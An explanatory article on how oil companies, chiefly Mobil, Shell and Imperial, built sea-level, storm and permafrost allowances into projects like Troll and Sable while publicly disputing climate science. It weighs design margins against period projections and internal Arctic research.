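# How oil companies designed for climate change while disputing it in public

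## The companies, the projects and the 2015 investigation

Between the late 1980s and the mid-2000s, several large oil companies designed platforms, pipelines and Arctic facilities for rising seas and a warmer climate. During much of the same period, they paid for advertising and lobbying that stressed how uncertain climate science was. Journalists compared the two activities in 2015, and people have argued since then about whether building for a higher sea proves that a company believes the sea will rise.

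The best-known pair of documents comes from Mobil. In December 1997 governments met in Kyoto, Japan, to negotiate binding cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. A few weeks earlier, Mobil bought space in the New York Times and the Washington Post to argue that climate science was "too uncertain to mandate a plan of action" that might do grave economic damage. Yet the year before, Mobil's engineers had written design specifications for the Sable project, a group of natural gas fields off Nova Scotia in eastern Canada. They wrote that a half-metre rise in the water level due to global warming "may be assumed" over the project's planned 25 years. Lieberman and Rust (2015) opened their Los Angeles Times article, *Big Oil braced for global warming while it fought regulations*, with this contrast.

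Alan Jeffers, a spokesman for Exxon Mobil, told the reporters that there was no contradiction. He said planners of large projects routinely take account of risks "likely and unlikely", including some related to climate. The reporters argued that the companies relied on climate projections for their investments while disparaging the same projections in public. Judging between these accounts requires knowing whose project Sable was, how engineers use a figure like half a metre, and what scientists were predicting when Mobil's engineers chose it.

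### Who owned what

Exxon and Mobil were rivals until their merger closed on 30 November 1999 (Democracy Now!, *Exxon and Mobil Complete Largest Industrial Merger in History*, 1999). Pitofsky, Anthony and Thompson (2001), explaining in *Statement of Chairman Robert Pitofsky and Commissioners Sheila F. Anthony* why the US Federal Trade Commission allowed the merger, ranked the two as the world's second- and fourth-largest vertically integrated oil companies, meaning companies that extract, refine and sell oil. The 1996 specification and the 1997 advertisement are therefore both Mobil's, from before Exxon became its parent company. The climate research that Exxon's scientists did in the 1980s is not direct evidence of what Mobil's managers had read. Much popular writing attributes the specification, the advertisement and the research alike to "Exxon".

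Imperial Oil is a Canadian company in which Exxon holds a controlling stake. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Imperial Oil Limited* gives the stake as 70%, alongside business figures for 1995. Imperial's *10-K* for 2003, its annual filing with the US securities regulator, gives 69.6%, with the rest held by the public and most shareholders at Canadian addresses. Imperial had its own engineers and its own research group in Calgary. That group reported to Exxon's headquarters in Houston and New Jersey, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What Exxon knew about global warming’s impact on the Arctic*, so what Imperial's researchers learned about the Arctic reached Exxon.

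It is harder to tell which company "Shell" refers to. Until 2005 Shell had two parent companies, one Dutch and one British, with many national companies under them, including Shell Oil in the United States, Shell Canada, and Norske Shell in Norway. The Los Angeles Times reported that "Shell Oil" announced in 1989 that it would raise the Troll gas platform in the North Sea, but Shell Oil is the American company, and Norske Shell ran the platform's construction. A sentence about "Shell" can easily treat an engineering decision in Norway and a lobbying decision in the United States as the work of one company.

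Oil companies spread the cost of large projects through joint ventures, in which each partner takes a percentage share. One partner, the operator, usually employs the engineers, writes the specifications and deals with the authorities, while the others pay their share of the bills and take the same share of the output. The Joint Public Review Panel (1997), which examined the Sable project for the Canadian and Nova Scotian authorities, listed four partners: Mobil Oil Canada Properties, Shell Canada, Imperial Oil Resources and Nova Scotia Resources. The newspaper named only the first three groups and left out Nova Scotia Resources, which belonged to the province. The National Energy Board (1997), the federal pipeline regulator, recorded that Mobil's and Shell's Canadian companies applied on behalf of the whole venture, in an application dated 30 May 1996.

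Mobil's engineers wrote the half-metre clause, and Exxon, through its stake in Imperial, paid for part of what they designed. Imperial's payment is weak evidence that anyone at Exxon had read the clause, let alone agreed with it. By the time Park wrote *ExxonMobil ready to drill, or do deals to get value from Sable*, Exxon and Mobil had merged, and the combined company was the operator, with a 50.8% stake.

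### How engineers design for a changing sea and thawing ground

Every large structure has a design life, the number of years its engineers intend it to serve. They use it in nearly every other calculation, including how much corrosion the steel must survive and how bad a storm the structure is likely to meet. Sable's design life was 25 years, but its owners could shut it down earlier or later. The Joint Public Review Panel noted that the partners meant to design the facilities so that they could work well beyond 25 years with proper inspection and repair. But the gas ran short, and Park reported a forecast that production would end in 2014, about ten years early.

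The longer a platform operates, the more likely it is to meet a rare storm. Offshore engineers commonly work with the "100-year storm", which has a 1% chance of being equalled or exceeded in any single year. Over *n* years, the chance of at least one such storm is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 22% for 25 years and about 39% for 50. This calculation assumes a steady climate. If storms grow stronger or the sea rises, waves that had a 1% annual chance of reaching a given height when the platform was new will be more likely to reach it near the end of the platform's life.

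A platform's deck is protected by its air gap, the clearance between the sea surface and the underside of the deck. Waves pass between the platform's slender legs fairly easily, but a crest that reaches the deck hits a broad, flat obstacle loaded with equipment, and the force on the structure rises sharply. Engineers therefore add up everything that could raise the water on the worst day and set the deck above the total. On a hypothetical platform with its deck 20 metres above the average sea level, high tide and storm surge (water piled up by wind and low pressure) might add 2 metres and the crest of the largest expected wave 16, leaving 2 metres of clearance. A half-metre rise in the average sea level would remove a quarter of that margin. In shallow water, the added depth also lets bigger waves through before they break. The Sable fields lie under only 20 to 80 metres of water.

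Oil projects on northern land are vulnerable to thawing permafrost, ground that normally stays frozen all year. Permafrost supports buildings and pipelines well while frozen, but when ice in the soil melts, the ground loses volume and strength unevenly. One pipeline support may sink while the next holds, bending the pipe between them. Heat from a building or a warm pipe can cause this by itself, so northern engineers worried about thaw long before they were asked about climate change. A warmer climate adds to the problem. Ken Croasdale, the senior ice researcher at Imperial, told an engineering conference in 1991 that any major development expected to last 30 to 40 years would have to assess the possible effects of global warming, the Los Angeles Times reported.

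Engineers usually prepare for a condition that may arise by adding a margin to the specification, called a design allowance. Its cost depends on when it is added. During design, making a platform half a metre higher requires somewhat longer legs, some more steel or concrete, and new calculations. Once the platform stands in the sea, the owner has to stop production, cut the legs and lift thousands of tonnes. Phillips Petroleum did this in 1987 at Ekofisk, in the Norwegian part of the North Sea, where it raised the platform decks by six metres because the seabed had sunk beneath them. Climate change did not cause the sinking, but engineers designing for the North Sea in the following years knew how expensive it could be if a deck stood too low.

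Structures on land are easier to repair, since a crew can re-level a sinking support or replace a length of pipe when trouble appears. Brian Flannery, Exxon's in-house climate adviser for three decades, told the Los Angeles Times that much of the shoring-up in the north happened as routine maintenance. The case for paying in advance is strongest offshore, where later repair is hardest. An engineer there can justify an extra half metre of deck height without thinking it probable that the sea will rise that much.

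### The projections an engineer could look up

Oil companies could learn from published research that the sea might rise. In 1983 the US National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, published a chapter by the oceanographer Roger Revelle, *Probable Future Changes in Sea Level Resulting from Increased Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide*. It estimated a rise of about 70 centimetres over a century: 12 from faster melting in Greenland, 12 from mountain glaciers, 17 from ice loss already under way, and about 30 from the expansion of sea water as it warms. Revelle put the error at 25% or more either way. The total excluded the possible break-up of the West Antarctic ice sheet, which could raise the sea by another 5 to 6 metres over several hundred years. Other studies from the mid-1980s gave estimates as high as two metres by 2100.

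The estimates then came down. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988 to assess the science, published its first report in 1990. Its *Policymakers Summary* projected that sea level would rise about 6 centimetres per decade if emissions kept growing, with a range of 3 to 10, reaching about 20 centimetres by 2030 and 65 by the end of the twenty-first century. It also gave two cautions relevant to platform design: vertical movement of the land can matter as much locally as the change in global sea level, and the worst damage would probably come from extreme events such as storm surges.

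In its second report, in 1995, the IPCC lowered its central estimate of sea level rise to about 50 centimetres by 2100, with a range of 15 to 95. Warrick, Le Provost and colleagues, in *IPCC Second Scientific Assessment*, attributed the reduction mainly to lower temperature projections. They also found that the emission scenario made little difference to sea level in the first half of the coming century, because much of the rise would come from the continuing response of oceans and glaciers to past warming. An engineer designing a structure to last 25 years could therefore ignore the politics of emissions almost entirely. The report also warned that shrinking permafrost could damage infrastructure on a large scale.

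The table compares these projections with Mobil's allowance. The last column is calculated by spreading each projected rise evenly over its period and scaling it to 25 years, counting the 1995 figures from 1990. Because scientists expected the rise to speed up, this method, if anything, overstates the rise in the early decades.

| Source | Projected rise | Even share for 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Revelle, 1983 | about 70 cm in a century, ±25% or more | about 18 cm (13–22) |
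| IPCC, 1990 | 6 cm per decade (3–10) | 15 cm (8–25) |
| IPCC, 1995 | about 50 cm by 2100 (15–95) | about 11 cm (3–22) |
| Mobil's specification for Sable, 1996 | 50 cm assumed for the project's life | 50 cm |

Mobil's engineers allowed for half a metre, twice the top of the highest range in the table, and their sentence gives no derivation. Half a metre is also the IPCC's 1995 central estimate for the whole period to 2100. A cautious designer may have applied the century's rise to a quarter of a century, though this is a guess. The comparison does rule out reading the figure as Mobil's forecast for 2024. The Los Angeles Times ends its story by saying that the sea off Nova Scotia is rising, as Mobil's engineers "originally forecast". The direction is right, but an engineer who writes that a rise "may be assumed" is setting a margin for other engineers to use. Even so, Mobil's engineers named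 global warming as the cause and included an allowance for it when they could have assumed no rise.

Mobil also published the scientists' range for sea-level rise. *Global climate change* (1997), a Mobil booklet for employees and shareholders, gives it as 15 to 95 centimetres by 2100. (A conference paper by a Mobil manager, bound with the booklet, gives the year as 2010, evidently a misprint.) *Global climate change* presents the width of the range as a sign of how little anyone knew, and says it was "far from clear" whether people were changing the climate for the worse. Mobil's engineers and its public affairs staff used much the same published science for different purposes.

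### How the reporters worked

The Los Angeles Times and the Energy and Environmental Reporting Project at Columbia University's Graduate School of Journalism conducted the investigation together. It took about a year and led to a series of articles. The first dealt with Exxon and Imperial in the Arctic. The second, the Los Angeles Times' *How Exxon went from leader to skeptic on climate change research*, traced Exxon's change of public position around 1990. The third extended the coverage to Mobil, Shell and the rest of the industry.

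The reporters went through hundreds of documents in the Imperial Oil collection at the Glenbow Museum in Calgary and the ExxonMobil Historical Collection at the University of Texas at Austin. They also read decades of published papers, an important source because Imperial's engineers had presented some of their work on warming at open conferences. They interviewed dozens of people, including former employees. Neither archive is Shell's, so the case against Shell rests more heavily on the company's announcements at the time, papers from shared projects, and what retired engineers remembered some 25 years later.

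Six foundations paid for the Columbia project, including the Energy Foundation and two Rockefeller family funds. The newspaper states that they had no influence over the articles. Some of these foundations also support climate campaigning, which is a reason to check the original documents where they survive, though not to doubt that the quotations are genuine. In the replies the newspaper printed, Exxon Mobil's spokesman disputed what the documents meant.

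A second investigation appeared the same year, and people often confuse the two. InsideClimate News (2021) spent eight months investigating Exxon's early climate research and its later use of scientific uncertainty to argue against regulation. A congressional committee reprinted this 2015 series in the record of a 2021 hearing. Some of the Texas documents appear in both series, but the material on platforms and pipelines comes mainly from the Columbia and Los Angeles Times team.

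### Main events, 1986 to 2007

Dates without another source come from the Los Angeles Times series.

- **1986:** Croasdale takes charge of Imperial's frontier research team in Calgary, which studies the effects of warming on Arctic operations until 1992.
- **1988:** The United Nations forms the IPCC. In August an Exxon public affairs manager drafts a memo advising the company to emphasise uncertainty.
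- **1989:** Shell announces that it will raise the Troll platform. An Exxon manager briefs the company's board on climate science and policy.
- **1990:** The IPCC publishes its first report. Exxon's board opposes a shareholder's proposal to cut emissions.
- **1992:** Exxon joins the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that campaigned against emission limits.
- **1994:** Engineers for Europipe, a gas pipeline to Germany with Statoil, Shell and Exxon among its owners, submit a design that takes climate change into account.
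- **1996:** Mobil's engineers write the half-metre allowance into the Sable specifications.
- **1997:** Mobil runs its advertisement before the Kyoto meeting.
- **1998:** Shell leaves the Global Climate Coalition.
- **1999:** Exxon and Mobil merge. Sable delivers its first gas in mid-December, according to MarineLink's *ExxonMobil Announces Completion of $2-Billion Sable Gas Project* (2000).
- **2002:** The Global Climate Coalition disbands.
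- **2007:** Exxon Mobil tells shareholders for the first time that climate change could hurt its profits, and publicly accepts that burning fossil fuels is a large part of the cause.

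## What the design documents say

Nearly all the evidence that oil companies designed for a changing climate comes from four projects: the Troll gas platform off Norway, the Sable gas fields off Nova Scotia, the Europipe gas pipeline to Germany and the Mackenzie Gas Project in northern Canada. Only the Sable evidence includes a written figure with a stated period and cause. The evidence for Troll is a company announcement, and the evidence for Europipe and Mackenzie is statements by engineers that give no figures.

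The Los Angeles Times reporters described the companies as "quietly safeguarding" such projects, though "quietly" is doubtful. Shell announced the change to Troll, Europipe's engineers wrote to European authorities, and Imperial's engineers spoke at public hearings. The consultant who worked on Sable was preparing an assessment for the Canadian government. Few newspaper readers would have come across any of this, but regulators and other engineers could have.

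| Project | Lead company | Author | Allowance | Reason given | Regulator's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troll, 1989 | Norske Shell | Shell, in an announcement | 1 or 2 m added to a planned 30 m | Rising sea | None reported |
| Europipe, 1994 | Statoil, the largest investor | Engineers for the owners, including Romke Bijker | Protections of unreported size | More frequent storms | German approval was part of the motive |
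| Sable, 1996 | Mobil | Mobil's engineers and a consultant, Bassem Eid | 0.5 m over 25 years | Rising sea | Assessment required, but no reported rule on sea level |
| Mackenzie, early 2000s | Imperial | Imperial | Warming "included in the design calculations" | Warming climate | Analysis of climate change required |

### Troll: a metre or two in the North Sea

Troll is the largest gas field in the North Sea and lies under about 305 metres of water. Norske Shell became its operator in 1979 (Gudmestad, 2019, *Management of Challenges During the Construction of Offshore Facilities*). In 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times, Shell announced that it was redesigning the field's $3 billion platform. The original plan put the platform 30 metres above the sea, and Shell decided to add a metre or two, saying that global warming would raise the sea level. A confidential 1988 Shell report had already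 listed offshore platforms among the assets that a rising sea might affect.

Two engineers described the thinking to the reporters a quarter-century later. Chris Graham, who had been Shell's chief offshore engineer, said that rising seas and growing waves were "really showing" in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and that the company took them seriously. Storms had battered the North Atlantic and the Gulf of Mexico, and engineers wondered whether climate change was the cause. Bob Bea, another Shell offshore engineer from that period, said hurricanes, which were already changing in intensity, had been the tip-off.

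Both men remembered waves and storms at least as vividly as the slow rise in average sea level. Their accounts also cover more than Troll. Part of the period Graham described came after the 1989 decision, and the North Sea's worst weather comes from winter storms, not hurricanes. Bea's remark is good evidence of what Shell's engineers were discussing, but not of how they set the height of Troll's deck.

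Sea level mattered more at Troll than at Sable because Troll had a long design life. Its gas facilities were to last 70 years, according to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *The Troll A platform is taller than the Eiffel tower* (2016). Tugs towed the platform out in May 1995, according to the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Giant without compare*, so 70 years of operation would last until about 2065. Revelle's 1983 estimate of 70 centimetres a century, spread evenly, comes to 49 centimetres over 70 years. The IPCC's 1990 central rate gives 42 centimetres. The highest estimates of the mid-1980s, two metres by 2100, give roughly 1.2 metres. Shell's addition was two to four times the rise based on Revelle's estimate, and it covered or nearly covered the rise based on the highest published estimates.

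### The sinking seabed as a rival reason

Shell's engineers had another reason to want a high deck. Extracting gas lowers the pressure in the reservoir, so the rock there carries more of the weight above it and compacts, and the seabed can sink. A platform standing on that seabed sinks with it. *A Review of Subsidence Monitoring Techniques in Offshore Environments* reports that this reduces the platform's air gap, which a rising sea would also do.

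Anyone designing for Norwegian waters in 1989 knew about seabed subsidence from Ekofisk, where Phillips had raised the platform decks two years earlier. Staff there noticed the problem in late 1984. In the Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *Seabed subsidence*, Steinar Undheim, a mechanic, recalls returning after several years on outlying platforms to find that a boat landing originally four or five metres above the water had disappeared. By the spring of 1985 the platforms had sunk 2.5 metres, and in places the seabed was sinking by 40 to 50 centimetres a year. Engineers concluded that the installations could no longer withstand the 100-year wave. The surveyors who measured Ekofisk in 1986 also had instructions to check two other fields, Valhall and Mobil's Statfjord, as a precaution, according to the museum.

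Ekofisk's soft chalk made it an extreme case, but Troll has been sinking too. The seabed there sank by almost a centimetre a year between 2000 and 2017, according to measurements from about 100 stations over the field reported in Gassnova's *More accurate measurements reservoir monitoring are in the pipeline* (2024). At that rate, a platform would lose nearly 70 centimetres of clearance in 70 years, more than the 49 centimetres of sea-level rise that Revelle's estimate implies. Together they come to about 1.2 metres, within the metre or two that Shell added.

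The match may be a coincidence, since the measurements date from long after the decision. But people working on the field seem to have considered sinking before it produced any gas. Ola Eiken, a former Statoil engineer, recalls in GEO ExPro's *An under-communicated factor for CCS* that Statoil wanted to monitor the seabed at Troll from the start to avoid another surprise like Ekofisk. An engineering article, *New platform proposal for West Troll gas field*, promoted one design partly because it would settle less than other concrete platforms.

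This evidence is circumstantial, while global warming is the reason Shell gave at the time. If Shell had added height only because of the seabed, it would have had no obvious motive to mention the climate. It is fair to conclude that climate change was a reason for the raise, and perhaps the main one, but it may not account for the whole metre or two.

Shell was also redrawing much of the platform for unrelated reasons. Planners considered 80 solutions for it, according to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum. According to the official information site Norwegian Petroleum, the authorities approved a development plan in 1986, and an updated plan in 1990 moved the gas processing ashore. That move cut the weight of the equipment on deck from close to 50,000 tonnes to 22,500, by Gudmestad's account, and builders did not start on the concrete until July 1991. Shell therefore added the metre or two while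 the platform was still on paper and other large changes were under way, when extra height was relatively cheap. Nobody has published the price of the added height; the $3 billion was for the whole platform.

The structure changed again during construction. Norske Shell was building another concrete platform, Draugen, and wave-tank tests showed that large waves could make it oscillate violently, which engineers call ringing. Stresses in parts of its single column were up to 70% higher than the design had accounted for. The engineers lengthened the slender part of the column to reduce the load from the waves, and added reinforcement. Gudmestad reports that Troll's engineers then took all the measures used on Draugen. The height of the finished platform therefore reflects several decisions and cannot be used to confirm the size of the climate allowance.

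Shell raised the height of a single gas platform, Troll, but campaigners have sometimes described the change too broadly. According to the Center for International Environmental Law's *A Crack in the Shell* (2018), Shell took the first steps in 1989 to protect its "offshore oil platforms" from rising seas, even as it joined the industry's efforts to sow public doubt. Shell joined the Global Climate Coalition only after announcing the change. The claim that the two overlapped is stronger if it refers to the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main American trade group, to which Shell had belonged for decades.

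Troll also provides no evidence about the two American companies, because neither was a partner in its first phase. Oil & Gas Journal's *Shell Orders Big Concrete Platform for Troll* lists the partners as Shell, Statoil, Norsk Hydro, Conoco, Total and Elf.

### Sable: half a metre off Nova Scotia

It is unclear who chose the half-metre figure for Sable. The Los Angeles Times attributes the sentence to Mobil's engineers, writing in their design specifications, but later in the same article calls Bassem Eid the "author of the report". Mobil had hired Eid's consultancy, Maclaren Plansearch, to carry out the environmental assessment for the Canadian government. Most likely, the consultancy supplied the figure and Mobil's engineers adopted it.

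Eid told the reporters by email that he had used "the engineering standards of the day" to account for how global warming might affect sea level. Big storms, monster waves and sea level rise were "all part of the discussion", he said, and global warming was widely discussed in the early 1990s. Climate change also came up in planning the bridge across the Northumberland Strait to Prince Edward Island, according to regulators and contractors who worked on it. So the half metre reflects a practice that was spreading through Canadian engineering, rather than special knowledge inside an oil company.

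No one appears to have ordered Mobil to include it. Canadian law required an environmental assessment, but the reporters say the government didn't explicitly require companies to consider climate change until the early 2000s. Still, a consultant writing for government reviewers in the mid-1990s could expect questions about it. The partners filed their applications in June 1996. The Joint Public Review Panel held 56 days of hearings on the applications and on plans for an onshore pipeline, taking sworn testimony and receiving 1,270 exhibits.

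The panel's discussion of extreme conditions covers the hundred-year wave but gives no figure for sea level. It mentions climate change in connection with measurements. Canadian guidelines called for offshore operators to collect weather and sea data, including profiles of water temperature and conductivity at different depths. The partners agreed to follow the guidelines except for the profiles. The panel observed that the profiles, along with storm records, would help identify the onset of climate change within the project's life, and recommended that the partners collect both. The companies had allowed for a higher sea in the design but asked to skip one of the measurements that might have shown the climate changing, though they may simply have wanted to save money.

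In 1997 the design was unfinished. The partners said they would meet international standards for extreme conditions but had not yet specified which ones, and Lloyd's Register, a certifying authority, was to verify the final design. The specification shows what Mobil told its designers to assume. The evidence that the finished platforms included the allowance is the newspaper's statement that Mobil designed and built them that way.

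### Half a metre against the projections

Revelle's estimate, the highest of the central projections, comes to 0.7 centimetres a year when spread evenly, or 17.5 centimetres in 25 years. Mobil's 50 centimetres was nearly three times as much.

A rise of 50 centimetres in 25 years is equivalent to two metres a century. Only the highest estimates of the mid-1980s had come near that rate. At Revelle's average rate, the sea would have taken 71 years to rise 50 centimetres.

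If the half metre were a forecast, Mobil's engineers would have been far more alarmed about sea-level rise than the scientists whose range the company printed a year later.

Local conditions do not explain the half-metre figure either. The Los Angeles Times points out that the sea off Nova Scotia is rising faster than the global average, and a local engineer might have known that it would. But local effects would have had to add another 1.3 centimetres a year, nearly twice Revelle's global rate, to bring the total to half a metre. The specification also attributes the entire rise to global warming.

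A cautious margin explains the number much better. Half a metre is a round figure, easy to add to a tide table. The partners also wanted facilities that could operate for well over 25 years, so a designer had reason to allow for a higher sea than the nominal design life required.

Offshore engineers in Canada were used to planning for events they did not expect to see. The Joint Public Review Panel explained that the national design standard let them leave an event out of the design only if its probability was below one in 10,000 a year. An event exactly at that limit has about a 0.25% chance of happening in 25 years. Sea-level rise is a trend and has no such annual probability, so the rule did not apply to it directly. Still, engineers who work to such a standard will allow for a hazard before it becomes likely.

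The Sable partners handled the gas itself in a similar way. Their average estimate for the six fields was 84.3 billion cubic metres of recoverable gas, with a 10% chance of more than 145.1 billion and a 90% chance of more than 32.3 billion. They widened the main offshore pipeline from 609 to 660 millimetres so that it could carry more gas than the six fields were due to supply. At Thebaud, the central field, they chose a platform with six legs over one with eight. The larger platform would have had room for compressors later, but they judged that this did not justify the cost.

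The wider pipe doesn't show that the partners expected the extra gas to come. The fields yielded only 60 billion cubic metres, according to *Sable Offshore Energy Project*, an account by the offshore regulator, CNSOPB. The partners paid for a margin only where it was cheap compared with adding it later. Specifying an extra half metre of water is consistent with that practice.

Most of the half-metre margin would have gone unused, though that does not mean the engineering was bad. The CNSOPB reports that production ran from December 1999 to December 2018 and that Exxon Mobil had removed all the platforms by November 2020. At the IPCC's 1990 central rate, the sea would have risen about 11 centimetres during those 19 years.

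### Europipe: storms and a German permit

Europipe carries gas from a platform in the North Sea to the German coast, crossing the Wadden Sea, which is shallow and ecologically fragile. Statoil was the biggest investor, and Shell, Exxon, Conoco and Total were among the other owners. The Los Angeles Times reported that engineers working for these companies submitted a document on the pipeline's construction to European authorities in 1994.

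Europipe's designers noted that the sea had risen over the previous century, and suggested that climate change could bring a "considerable increase of the frequency of storms". Storms are a greater worry for a pipeline than the height of the water, because waves and currents shift the sand on a shallow seabed and can uncover a buried pipe or leave a stretch of it unsupported. Engineers can respond by burying the pipe deeper, weighing it down with concrete, or choosing a more stable route. The newspaper gives no burial depth or wave height for Europipe, so its design allowance can't be compared with the projections.

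The engineers called climate change a "most uncertain parameter" but still concluded that the design should include protection against it. Romke Bijker, a Dutch engineer who co-wrote the specifications, recalled asking which aspects mattered most "if we look 50 years ahead". Fifty years is twice Sable's design life, and at Revelle's rate the sea would rise 35 centimetres in that time.

Bijker also told the reporters that the owners included the protections "in part" to convince the German authorities to let the project go ahead. The owners had a strong reason to want the permit whatever each company thought of climate science, so Europipe is weaker evidence of their own expectations than Troll, where no such demand is on record. The protections may still have been sincere, since an engineer can think a precaution sensible and also know that an official will ask for it.

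In the same year, representatives of the oil industry, insurers and several governments set up the Waves and Storms of the North Atlantic Group to find out whether climate change was making the weather worse. The group concluded that if carbon dioxide levels kept climbing, there would be "moderate increases" in storm surges along the North Sea coast and in wave heights in the North Atlantic. Europipe's engineers had allowed for a possible "considerable" increase in the frequency of storms. Storm frequency is a slightly different measure from surge and wave height, but as at Sable, the designers seem to have planned for something harsher than researchers thought most likely.

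### Mackenzie: warming in the calculations, little effect in the report

Imperial planned the Mackenzie Gas Project for the Mackenzie Delta, in the far north-west of Canada. It would have included pipelines, gas processing plants, airstrips, helipads and barge landings. Much of the ground there is permafrost, so a warmer climate threatened the foundations as well as the coast. By the early 2000s, when Imperial was preparing the project, the Canadian government explicitly required companies to consider climate change, which makes this the only one of the four projects where the analysis was clearly compulsory.

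Imperial answered with a 28-page report on what climate change could do to the project. According to the Los Angeles Times, the company acknowledged that "uncertainty exists" and that the northern environment could be affected, but concluded that the changes were unlikely to meaningfully affect what it planned to build. At a public hearing, however, an Imperial engineer said that "the project generally accepts that climate warming is occurring" and that the design calculations generally included it. Company engineers made similar statements at other hearings.

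These statements can both be true. Engineers who include warming in their calculations for permafrost assume that the ground will be warmer at the end of the project's life than at the beginning. They expect deeper thaw and weaker support, and choose the foundations accordingly. Warming of the expected size should then make little further difference to the finished structures. A finding of small effects may therefore depend on precautions the engineers have already taken.

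The report may also have been short and reassuring because a company seeking approval has an interest in reporting that its project faces few problems. Choosing between the explanations would require knowing the ground temperatures and foundation depths that Imperial assumed, which the newspaper did not report.

The Imperial engineer's statement to a public audience that warming was occurring is still the plainest acceptance of climate change in any of the four projects. Mobil's specification says designers "may" assume a higher sea, and Europipe's engineers wrote about what "could" happen. But Imperial's engineer spoke about a decade after the others wrote, when the science was firmer, and represented a company that the government had required to address the question. Imperial never built the project, so it never had to pay for the precautions.

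### How much of this was Exxon's

Exxon's own engineers are not reported to have produced any of the four designs, though popular accounts often attribute these projects to Exxon. Exxon was not a partner in the first phase of Troll. The Sable specification was Mobil's, and before the two companies merged, Exxon's only link to the project was Imperial's share.

Europipe is the closest example of a precaution that Exxon itself helped to pay for in the 1990s. But Exxon was one of several owners, with a smaller stake than Statoil, and the only engineer whose recollections are on record said the protections were partly due to the need for German approval. Exxon's link to the Mackenzie work is stronger, because Exxon Mobil owned most of Imperial, but that work dates from the 2000s and the government required it.

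The charge that Exxon prepared for global warming while disputing it in public rests mostly on research by its own scientists and by Imperial's engineers in Calgary.

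## What internal research told managers

Imperial Oil started drilling in the Canadian Beaufort Sea, north of the Mackenzie Delta, in the early 1970s and had sunk about two dozen exploratory wells there by the early 1990s. Thick ice and bitter cold made the work expensive, and when oil prices fell in the late 1980s the company began to cut back. Its engineers in Calgary had a commercial reason to read climate research, because a warmer Arctic might have less ice, which might make drilling there cheaper.

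For most of the studies below, the documents show what the researchers found and advised, but little about what managers decided. Even so, popular accounts often assume that the company accepted a researcher's finding and acted on it.

### A longer season in the Beaufort Sea

Ken Croasdale, who led the Calgary team from 1986 to 1992, was an ice engineer. He had worked in the Arctic since 1969 and specialised in platforms and pipelines that have to withstand ice, according to the career note in Croasdale (2016), a report for the Canadian Academy of Engineering. His team took its climate forecasts from two general circulation models, one from the Canadian Climate Centre and one from NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies. These models divide the atmosphere into a grid of boxes and calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. The team also used a climate change report from Environment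 Canada, the government's environmental agency.

The models predicted that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would double by 2050. At the time, the Beaufort Sea had about two months of open water a year, when companies explored and drilled. The team concluded that this season would lengthen to three months and possibly five. In 1992 Croasdale told an audience of academics and government researchers that a longer season could cut the cost of exploratory drilling and construction by 30% to 50%, the Los Angeles Times reported. That saving is plausible because a company pays for much of its equipment and crew even when ice prevents work, and one extra month would lengthen the working season by half.

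Croasdale also warned that higher seas and bigger waves could damage drilling platforms, processing plants, pump stations and the artificial islands from which companies drilled in shallow water. Thawing ground could shift under buildings and pipelines.

Croasdale did not recommend basing investments on the scenarios, because he thought the science was still uncertain. But he told Imperial to consider the possible "negative outcomes" and incorporate them in its plans. This advice guarded against two mistakes without requiring him to decide whether the forecast was right. Imperial could have lost its investment if it had expanded in the Beaufort Sea expecting a long season that never came, and it could have lost a plant if it had ignored a rise in sea level that did come.

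He was much surer about the cause of rising greenhouse gases. He told a conference of engineers in 1991 that burning fossil fuels was responsible and that "nobody disputes this fact". He also said nobody doubted the gases would double by the middle of the twenty-first century. That was an overstatement, because two years earlier an Exxon manager had shown the company's board estimates for the doubling date that ranged from 2030 to 2100.

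Imperial Oil's *The Application of Imperial's Research Capabilities to Global Warming Issues* (1991), a background paper for a longer company study, said that climate models were not yet reliable guides to the timing, size or regional pattern of climate change. But it also said that the fate of the sea ice would "largely determine how Imperial operates in the Arctic".

This kind of research was not unusual. The Canadian government published on the same subject. *Impacts of climatic change on the Beaufort sea-ice regime* (McGillivray, Agnew and colleagues, 1993) addressed the implications for the Arctic petroleum industry. Shell Western, which operated in Alaska, drew up a proposal in 1988 for research on predicting sea-ice severity, according to ClimateFiles, an online archive of company documents. Brian Flannery, Exxon's climate adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that companies did such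 work because of competition: "If you don't do it, and your competitors do, you're at a loss."

Croasdale's team was certainly right about the direction of change, but the newspaper's verdict that it was "spot on" is premature, because the forecast was for doubled carbon dioxide, which the team expected around 2050. The newspaper's figure also comes from the Chukchi Sea, the Beaufort's western neighbour, where the open-water season had grown by 79 days since 1979, according to Mark Serreze of the US National Snow and Ice Data Center. If the Beaufort's two-month season had grown by as much, it would have reached about four and a half months, which is within the forecast range, decades early. The Beaufort Regional Environmental Assessment's *Assessment Report on the Potential Effects of Climate Change* (2013) records that the ice in the Beaufort itself was thinning, mainly through the loss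 of older ice that had survived several summers.

It is not known what Imperial or Exxon did with the forecast, and Exxon Mobil did not answer the newspaper's questions about the steps it took after its scientists' warnings. The companies returned to the area much later, when they and BP bid $1.7 billion for rights to more than a million acres of the Beaufort Sea. They had held the rights since 2012, but by 2015 they had not begun drilling and had asked the Canadian government to extend the lease to 2028. Croasdale said they could be "taking a gamble" that the ice would soon break up. This was an outsider's guess, since he had left Imperial some 20 years before the bid and Exxon Mobil would not discuss its plans.

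### The frozen ground at Norman Wells

Imperial's most pressing worries were about its operations on land. It had processing facilities beside the river at Norman Wells, in the Northwest Territories, and a pipeline ran about 870 kilometres from there into Alberta. The company was also considering gas facilities in the Mackenzie Delta. It hired Stephen Lonergan, a geographer at McMaster University, to study how climate change would affect them.

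Lonergan used several climate models, including NASA's. All of them projected a warmer and wetter region, and he wrote that the effects "cannot be ignored". He expected more flooding at the riverside facilities, earlier break-up of the ice in spring, stronger summer storms and less stable permafrost. The company could therefore expect large bills for maintaining and repairing roads and pipelines.

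He worried more about the extremes than the average change. He advised the company that extreme temperatures and rainfall should be its greatest concern in future designs, because record droughts, floods and heat could come at any time. His superiors were most struck that the temperature could rise above freezing on almost any day of the year, which he recalled "shocked a lot of people".

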